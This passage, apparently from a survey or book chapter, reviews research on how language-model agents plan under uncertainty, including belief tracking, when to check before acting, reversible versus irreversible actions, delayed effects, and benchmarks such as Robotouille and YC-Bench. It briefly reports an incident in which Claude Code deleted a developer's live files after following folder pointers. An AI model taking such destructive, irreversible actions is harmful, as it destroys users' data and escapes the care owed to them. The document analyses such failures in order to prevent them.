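An agent needs probabilities to decide whether to check a hidden fact or risk a mistake. *Belief-State Engine* describes a program that calculates them with Bayes' rule and shows the language model only them, not the history of actions and observations. One test was a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time.

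One sound is not enough evidence to open a door, because the expected score is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If a second sound agrees with the first, the probability of choosing the safe door rises to 0.97 and the expected score to about 6.7. Without an explicit belief, GPT-4o opened a door immediately in all 40 games and chose the safe one in 32. It did the same when it kept a written description of its own belief. With the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and won 38 games.

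The size of this gain is uncertain, since the same set-up won only 21 of 25 games in a second batch. In a harder task, the agent attacked a computer network with 64 possible hidden states. The calculated belief did not clearly improve the score there, and the agent with the written belief had the highest average. A wrong belief can also make an agent too cautious. When the researchers stopped the program from using what the agent heard, the probability stayed at 50%, and the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

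*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies when an agent should stop looking for information and act. In its simplest task, one of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and each look inside a box multiplies the final reward by γ, a number below 1. With two boxes, one look reveals where the prize is, so an agent that looks first always earns γ. An agent that guesses earns p on average, where p is the probability that the likelier box holds the prize. It should therefore guess only if p is greater than γ. Even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, could follow the best policy when given the probabilities.

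A wrong deletion in the file task does harm, unlike a wrong guess in this game, which earns nothing. The file task assigned 1 to deleting an idle folder and −5 to deleting one in use, so deleting without looking is worth p − 5(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the folder is idle. If looking always reveals whether the folder is in use and γ is 0.9, the agent should delete without looking only when p is above 98%.

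In a more realistic task, an agent has to load a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip a header row. It can test each of these first or just run its code. A small program that predicts the format from the file's name is right about 67% of the time on each point, so it gets all three right only about 30% of the time. Agents trained by reinforcement learning alone did not learn when testing was worthwhile. They came closer to the best policy when Ding and colleagues put the predicted probabilities in the prompt, and even rough predictions helped.

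These results make Huang and colleagues' finding look less like a fixed limitation of language models. The same kind of model that writes "83%" into a PDDL file as a fact can weigh a probability sensibly when it is given a test and its cost. But a model's own confidence is a poor source for those probabilities. On general-knowledge questions, Ding and colleagues found an average gap of 0.62 between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Adjusting the stated values to match past results reduced the gap to 0.03.

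In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents query a separate program for where an object might be. The program lists the possible places with their probabilities and removes each place the agent has searched. Together, this program and a check for invalid actions improved ReAct and ReflAct agents on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the grid game BabyAI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved slightly on the first two, which it had already almost mastered, and substantially on BabyAI.

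The belief also helped more than a plain record of what the agent had seen. But Kumar and colleagues built it by hand from the rules of each game, so it contained information that the other agents lacked. In one task, the agent had to heat an egg hidden in the garbage can. Sonnet without the belief ran out of steps searching shelves and drawers where eggs never appear in the game. The belief listed the egg's possible locations, including the garbage can.

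Another comparison is more informative because both agents knew the same set of places where an object could be. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than in others, and told only one agent the probabilities. Both agents eventually solved about the same number of tasks, but the one with the probabilities found objects sooner.

### Deciding what to look for

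All these belief trackers need a list of possible states before they start. If the list omits "a billing program still writes to exports", updating will never raise the probability of that state.

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, present InfoSeeker, an agent that prompts its language model before each plan to list what it might be wrong about and propose actions to find out. In one task, a robot's controls are reversed, so "left" moves it right. InfoSeeker tries all four directions, records what each one does and then plans its route. A competing planner keeps repeating the same failed combination of moves.

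The table shows the percentage of tasks completed within 100 steps when something about the world was hidden or different from what the agent expected. "Best other" is the highest score among ReAct and three versions of agents that revise their plans after feedback.

| Hidden problem | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best other | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
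| Robot arm misses by a fixed distance | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Robot's controls are reversed | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Paint tubes have the wrong labels | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Paint container is already dirty | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Unknown block in storage, one stack | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
| Unknown block in storage, several stacks | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

The 74-point gain in Fang and Ke's abstract comes from the robot-arm task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was ten points. On the hardest stacking task, InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative. The overall results still favour looking before acting, and warning the other agents that their information might be wrong did not produce the same effect. With the warning, the best of them completed 28% of the single-stack tasks, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. Gemini and GPT-4o are both old models, and newer ones may test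 their assumptions without a separate stage.

The robot can try its controls at little risk, but some facts are easier to get from a person. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent asks the user a question when the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden on the user. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds.

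In the file task, the agent could ask the customer whether anything still uses the exports folder. If the answer is reliable, the agent would delete the folder in the 80% of cases where it is unused and leave it alone otherwise, for an expected value of 0.80. Relying on one imperfect check has an expected value of 0.40, so asking is better unless the interruption reduces the value by more than an extra 0.40.

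If the customer is away, the agent can repeat the check. If the checks are independent, two are worth 0.64, three 0.74 and four 0.77. If each check subtracts 0.05 from this value, the agent should run up to three and delete the folder only if all three find nothing.

Agents don't reliably follow a stopping rule like this, even when they know the relevant facts. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports tests of agents, mostly small models, searching sources that sometimes failed. Telling the agents the step limit, the cost of a call or the number of failures so far changed when they stopped, but they still didn't base the decision on the evidence. Qwen3-8B stopped too soon when it was allowed to answer without evidence. On questions whose source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. Every model did better when the surrounding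 program enforced the stopping rule than when the model was instructed to follow it.

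## Why replanning cannot repair an irreversible action

When one of Huang and colleagues' agents guessed wrong about a door, the environment rejected the move and the agent replanned from the same room. Replanning worked because the mistake left the agent no worse off. Planning researchers had argued in the 2000s about how much this condition matters, after a very simple planner won a competition.

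### The planner that ignored the odds

The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, set problems in which actions could go wrong with known probabilities. Most entrants reasoned about those probabilities, but the winner threw them away. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it worked:

1. Before starting, it rewrote the problem so that each action always had its most likely outcome.
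2. FF, a fast conventional planner, found a plan for the rewritten problem.
3. The program followed the plan until something unexpected happened, then made a new plan from the new situation, still using the rewritten problem.

Yoon and colleagues later built a second version, which turns every possible outcome into a separate action. FF can then plan as if it could choose the outcomes. The table shows how many of 30 trials each version completed on five of the 2004 problems.

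| Problem | What a mishap does | Most likely outcome (the 2004 winner) | Any outcome | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | A block falls on the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, with roadside help | The driver pays for a spare tyre | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, without roadside help | The car is stranded | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky double moves | The puzzle can become unsolvable | 0 | 11 | 17 |
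| Stacking blocks that may explode | The table or a needed block is destroyed | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The two driving problems make the best comparison because they are nearly the same. In both, the car may get a flat tyre on the way. In one, the driver can call for a spare, and both versions of FF-Replan always arrive. In the other, the driver can't call for a spare and has to choose the route that has spare tyres along it. Both versions arrive only seven times in 30 on this problem. Another entrant arrived all 30 times, so the problem could be solved by choosing the right road at the start.

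The second version also did better than the official winner in eight of the nine domains of the 2006 competition, including some with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues looked into why and found that the exploding-blocks problems were much easier than in 2004. Many of the driving problems needed no careful choice of route, and their planner seemed to have been lucky on others. They concluded that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

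### The climber

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, describe the conditions a problem must meet for a replanner to do worse than a planner that uses the probabilities. Their simplest example, as retold in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Someone is certain to put the ladder back if the person calls for help, but climbing down without it carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

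Climbing down has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of a fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action ignores the fall and treats the climb as certain to succeed. It chooses to climb because that takes fewer steps than calling for help and using the ladder. A planner that can assume any possible outcome also climbs, because a successful climb is the shortest route to the ground.

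Let p be the chance that the climb succeeds and v the chance of still reaching the ground safely after a slip, with as much replanning as the climber likes. The overall chance of success is

$$p + (1-p)\,v$$

Replanning affects only v, the chance of still getting down after a slip. If a slip leaves the climber back on the roof, v is 1 and the climber gets down eventually, after an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 attempts. If calling for help takes two steps, climbing is quicker on average, and the planner that ignored the odds was right. If a slip is fatal, v is 0 and the chance of success stays at 60%, however good the replanning is. Paglieri and colleagues' planning advantage is then zero, because every plan available after the fall is worth the same.

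The third way to simplify the problem keeps some information about probability. It gives each outcome a cost of −log(probability), so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one whose exact sequence of outcomes is most likely. The successful climb then has a cost of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner calls for help. But this method can fail elsewhere because it evaluates each sequence separately. Suppose one action can reach the goal in three ways, each with probability 0.3, and another can reach it in only one way, with probability 0.5. The planner chooses the second action, although the first succeeds 90% of the time.

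Little and Thiébaux give three conditions: more than one route leads to the goal, the agent's choices affect which route it takes, and the agent can avoid a dead end without giving up on the goal. The file task meets all three. The agent can delete exports directly or redirect the address first. Both may reach the goal, but only direct deletion risks losing records.

A climber who slips harmlessly has a fresh 60% chance on the next attempt, but repeating the same action in the file task would give the same result, because whether a program uses the exports folder is a fixed fact. The figure of 1.67 attempts would therefore not apply to the file task even if the loss were harmless. The agent would have to learn from the first failure and do something else.

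Replanning can still limit the damage after an irreversible mistake. If the agent finds out within ten minutes that the billing program needed the exports folder, it cannot recover the deleted records, but it can recreate the folder for later ones and warn the customer before the nightly run.

### Planners that allow for bad luck

Planners still used simplified problems after the 2007 dispute, but they changed how they handled the outcomes that the simplification left out. Röger and Keller (2018), in *Planning and Optimization*, note that the winners in 2004, 2006 and 2008 all used simplified problems in some form.

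One improved planner randomly generates many possible futures in advance, each fixing how every action will turn out, and finds the best plan in each. It then averages the results for each first action. In the climber problem, climbing fails in about four out of ten futures and calling for help fails in none, so the planner calls for help.

Yoon, Ruml and colleagues sped up this slow method in *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning* by evaluating only actions that begin the best plan in at least one sampled future. They also showed how this shortcut can leave out the safe action. Suppose a safe route always reaches the goal in two steps, while five different gambles each reach it in one step half the time and otherwise lead to a dead end. In any one future, at least one gamble usually works, and the planner picks it because it is shorter. All five fail in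 only 1/32 of futures, so with ten sampled futures the safe route is considered only about 27% of the time. The shortcut favors gambles because it picks a plan for each sampled future using the outcomes in that future, which the agent can't know when it has to choose.

Language-model agents that simulate plans could make a similar mistake. FLARE, for example, evaluates only the first actions that its model generates. If redirecting the exports address is not among them, FLARE cannot select it, however many simulations it runs.

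Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, instead let the planner prepare for a limited number of surprises. The designer labels some outcomes of each action as normal and the rest as exceptions. The planner uses the true probabilities until k exceptions have occurred, then plans as if no more will occur. The 2004 winner is the case where k = 0 and each action has one normal outcome. With k = 1, a planner for the climber problem would include the possible fall in its calculations before choosing an action. However, Pineda and Zilberstein's mathematics requires the goal to stay reachable from every situation the agent can get into, so a designer would have to represent a fatal fall as a heavily penalized outcome from which the climber can continue.

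### When to check first

These planners knew the probabilities of every outcome. An agent on a server can sometimes do better than weigh the odds, because it can look before it acts. Suppose the agent is about to act on an assumption that is false with probability q, and that acting on it when it is false is worse than the safe alternative by an amount L. Acting without a check then has an expected loss of qL. A perfect check costs c, whatever it finds, and removes that loss. The agent should therefore check first if

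$$c < qL$$

We can also write this as q > c/L. If a failed copy wastes two seconds and a check takes two seconds, checking first is never worthwhile, because q would have to be more than 1. If losing a day of payment records is a thousand times worse than the effort of a check, the agent should check whenever the chance of a false assumption is above 0.1%. An agent with a 20% chance of being wrong should therefore make the copy without checking, but check before an action that could lose the payment records.

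In the file task, q is 0.20 and L is 5, so a perfect check is worth 1.00 to an agent that would otherwise delete the folder. A check that catches the billing program only 60% of the time is worth 60% as much, or 0.60, which is the rise from −0.20 to 0.40 calculated earlier.

The rule assumes that the agent would otherwise go ahead. An agent that would otherwise leave the folder alone gains from a perfect check only when the folder turns out to be idle, and then it gains G, the benefit of acting. For an agent that already makes the better of the two choices, the check is worth

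$$\min\{\,qL,\;(1-q)\,G\,\}$$

In the file task, where G is 1, the check is worth 0.80. If the agent can also redirect the address first, which is worth 0.90 in either case, L rises to 5.90 and G falls to 0.10, the effort saved by not redirecting. The check is then worth only 0.08. So a good plan that works in both cases can protect the agent better than more checking.

The hard part is estimating q, because an agent that has not thought of the billing program effectively sets it to zero. A run of successes can also make an agent set q too low. In the September 2026 incident described earlier, after ten similar jobs had gone well, Claude Code followed folder pointers to a developer's live files and deleted them. Ten successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each job had a 7% chance of disaster, all ten would go well about half the time (0.93¹⁰ = 0.48).

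The loss in that case was large, and a single command can list such pointers on a Windows machine, so checking for them was worthwhile under the rule even if the danger seemed remote. The agent deleted more than 400 files a second, so a better plan made one minute later would have come too late to save thousands of them.

### Keeping options open

An agent can also wait. Suppose the nightly billing run will show for certain whether anything still reads exports. Deleting the folder this afternoon is worth −0.20, and never deleting it is worth 0. Keeping it overnight and deleting it in the morning if nothing has used it is worth 0.80, minus the cost of a night's storage. Economists call the gain from being able to choose later, with more information, option value.

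Waiting has option value only if the agent can learn something in the meantime; otherwise, it just delays the same decision. An agent that cannot check the hidden facts, wait, or find a safer method may do best to stop and ask someone.

For the same reason, it is better to put irreversible steps last. Suppose the agent copies and deletes the four folders one at a time, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that a copy fails after the agent has already deleted at least one original is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9³) = 24%. The customer's folders are then split between two servers, and the agent can no longer simply call off the move. If the agent makes all the copies before deleting anything, a failed copy leaves the old server complete.

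Delaying the deletion requires both servers to hold the data in the meantime. In some tasks, the irreversible step has to come early because other steps depend on it, as when an agent must pay for a licence before installing the software. Putting the deletion last gives the agent more time to notice the billing program, but doesn't make it look. The eight-step plan copied everything before deleting anything and still lost the records.

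The agent could also replace the irreversible step with a reversible one. If it renames the exports folder instead of deleting it, a program that needs the folder will probably report an error, and the agent can change the name back. The billing program might lose the few minutes of records it tried to write in between, rather than all those written since the copy. Renaming the folder also reveals the hidden fact, which deleting it would reveal only after the damage was done.

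### Four kinds of action

In April 2026, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sorted agents' actions by how far their effects can be undone.

| Class | What the agent can do afterwards | Zhai and colleagues' example | In the file task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo | Reading a file | Listing exports |
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state exactly | Setting a flag | Renaming an idle folder |
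| Compensable | Reach a different but acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | Sending a wrong bill, then a corrected one |
| Irreversible | Nothing acceptable | Deleting unique data without a backup | Deleting exports while it is in use |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", meaning actions that leave the world unchanged, like the sensing actions described earlier. The name is unfortunate because the word usually describes an action that has the same effect whether you do it once or twice, and deleting a folder fits that description.

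What an agent knows is separate from what it has done to the world. A program can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting the prompt short, but it can reverse changes to the world only as far as the available actions allow. This is why the experimenters had to reset the world between attempts in Reflexion.

The central proposition concerns a user who changes the request partway through, so that a past action may conflict with the new request. If the conflicting action was read-only, the agent has nothing to undo, and if it was reversible, the agent has to perform the inverse action. If it was compensable, some loss remains that no planner can avoid, and if it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully meet the new request. The proof takes four lines because each case follows from the definition of the class. The proposition's usefulness therefore depends on how accurately actions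 are labeled, but it explains why a better model doesn't help, because no later plan can change which actions the agent has already taken.

According to a corollary in Zhai and colleagues' paper, a run of n steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are neither read-only nor reversible, where ρ is the share of available tools that are one or the other. This doesn't follow, because an agent doesn't use all its tools equally often. It can leave a dangerous tool until last, so that nothing it does before then is irreversible. In the paper's own benchmark, the first eight steps are always read-only or reversible, even when ρ is only 0.25 and the formula predicts at least six that are neither.

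### An experiment with changed requests

Zhai and colleagues tested rollback in 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3. The agent used simulated tools to plan an event, arrange a trip or publish a report in 12 to 15 steps. Just after the agent's first compensable action, the user made a request that contradicted that action. For example, after the agent sent a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue.

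The Revision Absorber method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for the steps after that point, and makes a new plan from there, leaving earlier work in place. The table compares it with four alternatives. Another copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5, and the token counts include the tokens it used.

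| Response to the changed request | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Rolled back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Carried on with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

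Rolling back to the earliest conflict did about as well as starting again and discarded far fewer completed steps, but it used more tokens. Both scored well below the agent that knew about the change from the start, by at least 0.6 points. This gap is the most relevant result for irreversible actions because undoing mistakes was a poor substitute for having the information before acting, even with tools built to support undoing.

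The benefit of rolling back over carrying on is less clear. Most of it came from requests that tightened a limit, such as a new maximum budget (2.72 compared with 1.92). Zhai and colleagues tested both approaches with four different shares of read-only and reversible tools. The rollback agent scored higher at only one of the four levels, tied at two and scored slightly lower at the other.

They also varied when the new request arrived, using a scripted stand-in for the model. When it arrived after the agent had taken all its compensable and irreversible actions, the choice of method made little difference to quality, with scores ranging only from 2.89 to 3.11.

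In all these runs, only the user's wishes changed, and the user told the agent, so the agent never had to discover that something was wrong. In the file task, the customer wants the same thing throughout, and the deletion conflicts with a fact that was true before the agent started. The classes of action still apply, but the experiment did not test whether an agent would notice such a conflict or know when to start rolling back.

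Zhai and colleagues conclude that the way to reduce unavoidable losses is to change the tools or the order of work by offering ways to cancel, making actions reversible by default, and postponing irreversible steps. A server that moved deleted folders to a recycle bin for a week would protect the customer's records even if the agent failed to account for billing.

### Learning what can be undone

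Someone still has to decide whether an action can be undone. In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), a program learns this from experience. After each action, it checks whether the agent returns to the earlier state within a set number of steps, and it keeps a running average of the results. Actions from which the agent rarely returns get a low score and a penalty. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also returns the agent to its previous state.

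In a simple grid world with a cliff, this cut the number of falls by more than 99.8%, and putting the agent back mattered most in the tests. But putting it back means resetting a variable in a simulator, and there is no such variable for the deleted records in the file task. The estimate is also hard to obtain outside a simulator, because the agent learns that an action is irreversible by taking it and failing to return.

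### What "undo" restores

People find it hard to label actions too. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classified 536 agent tools on a five-level scale from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Of the 31 tools first labelled fully restorable, one kept that label and 30 moved to a more serious level. One reviewer with AI assistance is weak evidence about the right labels, but the result suggests that tools are easily labelled restorable even when the label is hard to justify.

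Waghmare and Sufi call an action fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state completely, the agent already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. Their experiments, published in November 2026, mostly concern the first condition and a problem the three conditions don't cover, which is that someone may have done useful work since the agent's mistake.

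One experiment tested three ways of undoing a program's edit to a text file. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file. The second restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the program's version and the current file, and tried to remove only the program's edit. Each result in the table was the same for all four test files.

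| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Edit undone, colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Edit undone, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Edit undone, colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept |

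Restoring the whole file always brought back the original text, so a test that compared the file only with its starting state would count it as a perfect undo. But restoring the whole file was also the only method that destroyed a colleague's work. When two people had changed the same line, the safer methods left the decision to a person.

If the agent created a database table by mistake, deleting the table returned the database to its starting state, but it also erased any rows that other users had added in the meantime. Changes to existing rows were harder to undo because the database made each change permanent before replying to the agent, so a later "rollback" command could not reverse it. The agent could restore the old values only if it had saved them beforehand and nobody else had changed the same row since.

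Programmers use Git to track versions of their code. Its standard command for undoing the latest saved version steps back by one version. This worked when the agent's version was still the latest, but if a colleague had saved a newer one since, the command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place.

Whether closing a browser tab permanently destroys a draft depends on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in an editor with formatting unless the tab had stayed open. All three restored the draft if the page saved a copy after every keystroke.

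These were small, hand-picked tests of changes made one after another, so they show how an undo can fail but not how often it does. They also did not test what happens when outsiders see a result. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, sending a message to outsiders is irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because the recipients may already have read it.

Even if the old server has a backup, restoring it may not undo the deletion in the file task. Suppose the agent copies exports at noon and deletes the folder at one o'clock. The copy lacks the last hour's records. By the next morning, the billing program may have created a new exports folder and written new records to it, and restoring the noon copy over that folder would erase them. If the program prepared the night's bills from an empty folder and sent them, restoring the records will not recall the bills. The customer can send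 corrected bills, so this last mistake is compensable, but correcting it takes more work than writing a better plan.

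## What delayed effects do to plans and to feedback

In the file task, nobody sees that payment records are missing until the billing program runs at night. Delays like this weaken both step-by-step agents and fixed plans. A step-by-step agent has no result to react to until the effect appears. A fixed plan can continue without results, but whoever writes it has to know in advance how long each step takes.

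### Pending or failed

Suppose the new server is short of space and the agent orders another disk. One order in ten gets lost without an error message. The rest arrive after 5 to 15 minutes, with every time in that range equally likely. A minute after ordering, the agent lists the server's disks and finds nothing new. If it assumes the order was lost and orders again, the second order is unnecessary nine times in ten.

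Let q be the chance that an order gets lost, and F(t) the share of successful orders that arrive within t minutes. If no disk has appeared after t minutes, the chance that the order is lost is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,(1-F(t))}$$

If the list is still empty after one minute, the chance that nothing will be delivered is 10%, the same as before the agent looked. That chance rises to 18% after ten minutes and 53% after 14, and the agent can be sure only after 15 minutes. An agent that doesn't know the usual delivery time can't tell how much an empty list means, however often it checks.

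Checking the order's status is better than looking for the disk. Before ordering, the agent creates a request identifier, a unique code that the supplier stores with the order. The agent can then use this code to look up the status.

| Status | What has happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The supplier is working on the order | Wait, or do something else |
| Completed | The disk is installed, even if the confirmation got lost | Continue |
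| Failed | The supplier has given up | Order again with a new identifier, or replan |
| No record | The order got lost or is still on its way | Send it again with the same identifier |

Reusing the identifier in the last case prevents a duplicate. If the first order turns up after all, the supplier recognises the repeated identifier and doesn't create a second order. This works only if the supplier supports such identifiers and the agent still has the right one. If the agent's program drops the identifier when it summarises a long transcript, the agent will probably create a new one, and the supplier will treat the repeat as a new order. The program can avoid this by storing identifiers outside the prompt.

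### Acting before the evidence arrives

A status check covers only the action itself, so the deletion of exports would show as "completed" hours before the bills go wrong.

Suppose evidence of an error arrives d steps late, and each of those steps has an independent chance r of being irreversible. The chance that the agent takes at least one irreversible action in the meantime is

$$1 - (1-r)^d$$

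If an event has an independent 10% chance of occurring at each step, the probability that it occurs at least once during a five-step delay is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For a ten-step delay, the probability is about 65%.

Only some irreversible actions make the original error worse. If half of them depend on the mistaken belief, the chance of a harmful one in five steps is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%. But the steps may not be independent. An agent that wrongly believes it has copied everything will delete the originals because that is the next step, so the true risk can be much higher than the formula gives.

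Replanning after every step doesn't help until the evidence arrives. The agent can instead wait for it before continuing, which reduces d to zero, or do reversible work first, which lowers r.

### Putting the wait into the plan

Delay also makes it more useful to plan parallel work. If copying exports takes 40 minutes and copying photos takes 30, a plan that starts them together saves half an hour, provided the server can do both at full speed.

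A plan that schedules steps by time depends on accurate estimates of how long each step takes. If an agent plans to delete the original photos 30 minutes after it starts copying them, and the copy takes 35 minutes, the agent will delete the originals while the copy is still running. Planning to delete them once the copy has finished is safer, but the agent then has to check the copy's status.

Language models can write schedules of this kind when there are few actions, but they usually fail when there are many. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks whose steps had different durations and could partly overlap. A schedule counted as correct only if it was valid and took the least possible time. When the models wrote schedules directly, 96% were correct for tasks with five actions and 5% for tasks with 100. When the models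 only translated the task into constraints and a scheduling program produced the schedule, 83% were still correct at 100 actions.

In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the translation method reached 98.8% accuracy. When the experimenters changed the task partway through, for example by adding work, accuracy fell to 46.1% if the model rewrote all the constraints and to 84.5% if it changed only the affected ones. In the second case, finished actions stayed as they were, running actions kept their start times, and the program rescheduled the rest. An agent that replans while something is pending therefore needs to carry it over into the new plan. If the agent with the missing disk replans from the list of installed disks alone, the new plan will probably include ordering a disk.

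### Robotouille

*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated kitchen where some actions take time. The agent gets a written description of the kitchen, a list of valid actions and an order such as a lettuce and chicken sandwich. When it puts chicken on a stove, the simulator marks the chicken as cooking and, a few steps later, as cooked. The chicken stops cooking if the agent takes it off early.

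The benchmark has ten kinds of task without delays and ten with them, each in ten versions of the kitchen. In the tasks without delays, the agent makes sandwiches and burgers whose meat is already cooked. The tasks with delays start with raw ingredients and add fried food and soup. To make soup, the agent has to fill a pot and boil the water. An agent succeeds only if it finishes within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps, so it can't wait at the stove after every action.

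GPT-4o did best of the four models. As a ReAct agent, it solved 47% of the tasks without delays and 11% of those with them. When it wrote the whole plan at the start, reasoning about each step, it solved 14% and 1%, respectively.

The fall from 47% to 11% overstates the effect of delay, because the delayed tasks are also longer and involve more equipment. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore made cooking instant in three of them. ReAct's success rate rose from 30% (9 of 30 attempts) to 53% (16 of 30), so delay probably matters, but the test is small.

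ReAct did better than whole plans in Robotouille, the opposite of GPT-4o's result in the October test against formal semantics. Robotouille, unlike that test, gives the agent an error message after an invalid action and lets it try again. This version of ReAct also wrote a plan before each action and kept only its previous reasoning and action in the prompt, so it was closer to an agent that replans at every step than to one that never plans.

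Most failures on the delayed tasks came from misusing stations or misunderstanding the order, and had little to do with waiting. A station such as a stove or cutting board works only when it holds exactly one item. Breaking this rule caused 53% of the failures on the delayed tasks, compared with 25% on the tasks without delays. The delayed tasks use more kinds of station, which gives the agent more chances to get stuck. In one run where every stove was occupied, the agent picked up bread from a stove to make room for chicken, put the bread back to free its hands, and repeated this. Misunderstanding the order caused 34% of the failures on the delayed tasks and 64% on the others.

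On three delayed tasks, giving the agent more detail about the rules reduced failures from crowded stations from eight to four. The success rate rose only from 30% to 40%, partly because other errors became more common, and this difference could be due to chance. The agent often assumed that meat on a stove was already cooked, mistaking a pending action for a finished one, which is the opposite of the error behind ordering a disk twice.

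Agents that started the slow jobs first succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 6% for those that didn't. Only one of the 11 successful runs on delayed tasks used the fewest possible steps, and the extra steps in the others often came from waiting idly while food cooked.

### Newer models in the same kitchen

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o. Li, Yan and Mortazavi (2026) reran the benchmark with three of them in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models*. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, along with the original GPT-4o results. The newer models had a looser step limit, so their results are not strictly comparable with GPT-4o's.

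| Model | Whole plan, no delays | ReAct, no delays | Whole plan, delays | ReAct, delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 47 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 74 | 0 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 53 | 0 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 92 | 4 | 60 |

The low scores for whole plans are weak evidence against planning ahead, because each model call was limited to 4,096 tokens, including reasoning. A ReAct agent can use that many tokens for every action, while a planner has to fit dozens of steps into one call. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, may have run out of tokens.

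Li, Yan and Mortazavi also built an agent that keeps an updated map of the kitchen, sees what each possible action would do, and gets a warning when it returns to an earlier situation. On delayed tasks, this raised Qwen3's success rate from 31% to 72% but Gemini's only from 60% to 66%. On tasks without delays, Qwen3 reached 90% with the map and warnings alone, compared with 74% for ReAct, which suggests that repetition causes much of the trouble.

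*MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, October 2026) reports that a ReAct agent using GPT-5.1 solved 63.6% of the tasks without delays and 24.7% of those with them. The paper's own system, in which a conventional planning program writes a new plan after every step, solved 71.2% without delays and 41.3% with them. GPT-5.1 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash but did much worse as a ReAct agent, so the prompts and step limits must matter a good deal. None of these is a current frontier model.

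Robotouille may not be a good measure of planning around delays. Zhang and colleagues' methods all scored near zero on the final schedules, except one at 17.5%, and many of the failures were mistakes in tracking minor details of the simulator. They built their own kitchen tasks to leave those details out.

### A company run for a year

In the benchmark *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026), delays last for weeks or months. The agent runs a simulated company for a year, starting with $200,000 and eight employees. It accepts contracts, assigns employees to them and moves the clock forward to the next event.

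About a third of the clients are bad. Nothing identifies them in advance, and they offer good money, but once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples and the company almost always misses the deadline. It then gets no payment and owes a penalty of 35% of the advertised price. With the other clients, each finished contract builds trust, which can eventually halve the work on later contracts. Each finished contract also raises the salaries of everyone who worked on it, so the agent may find out only months later that it took too many badly paid jobs.

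He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 consistently ended above their starting capital. A simple program that always took the highest-paying contract and assigned everyone to it went bankrupt every time. The table shows seven of the models and their average final funds, from He and colleagues' leaderboard. Notes are entries in a file that stays in the prompt all year.

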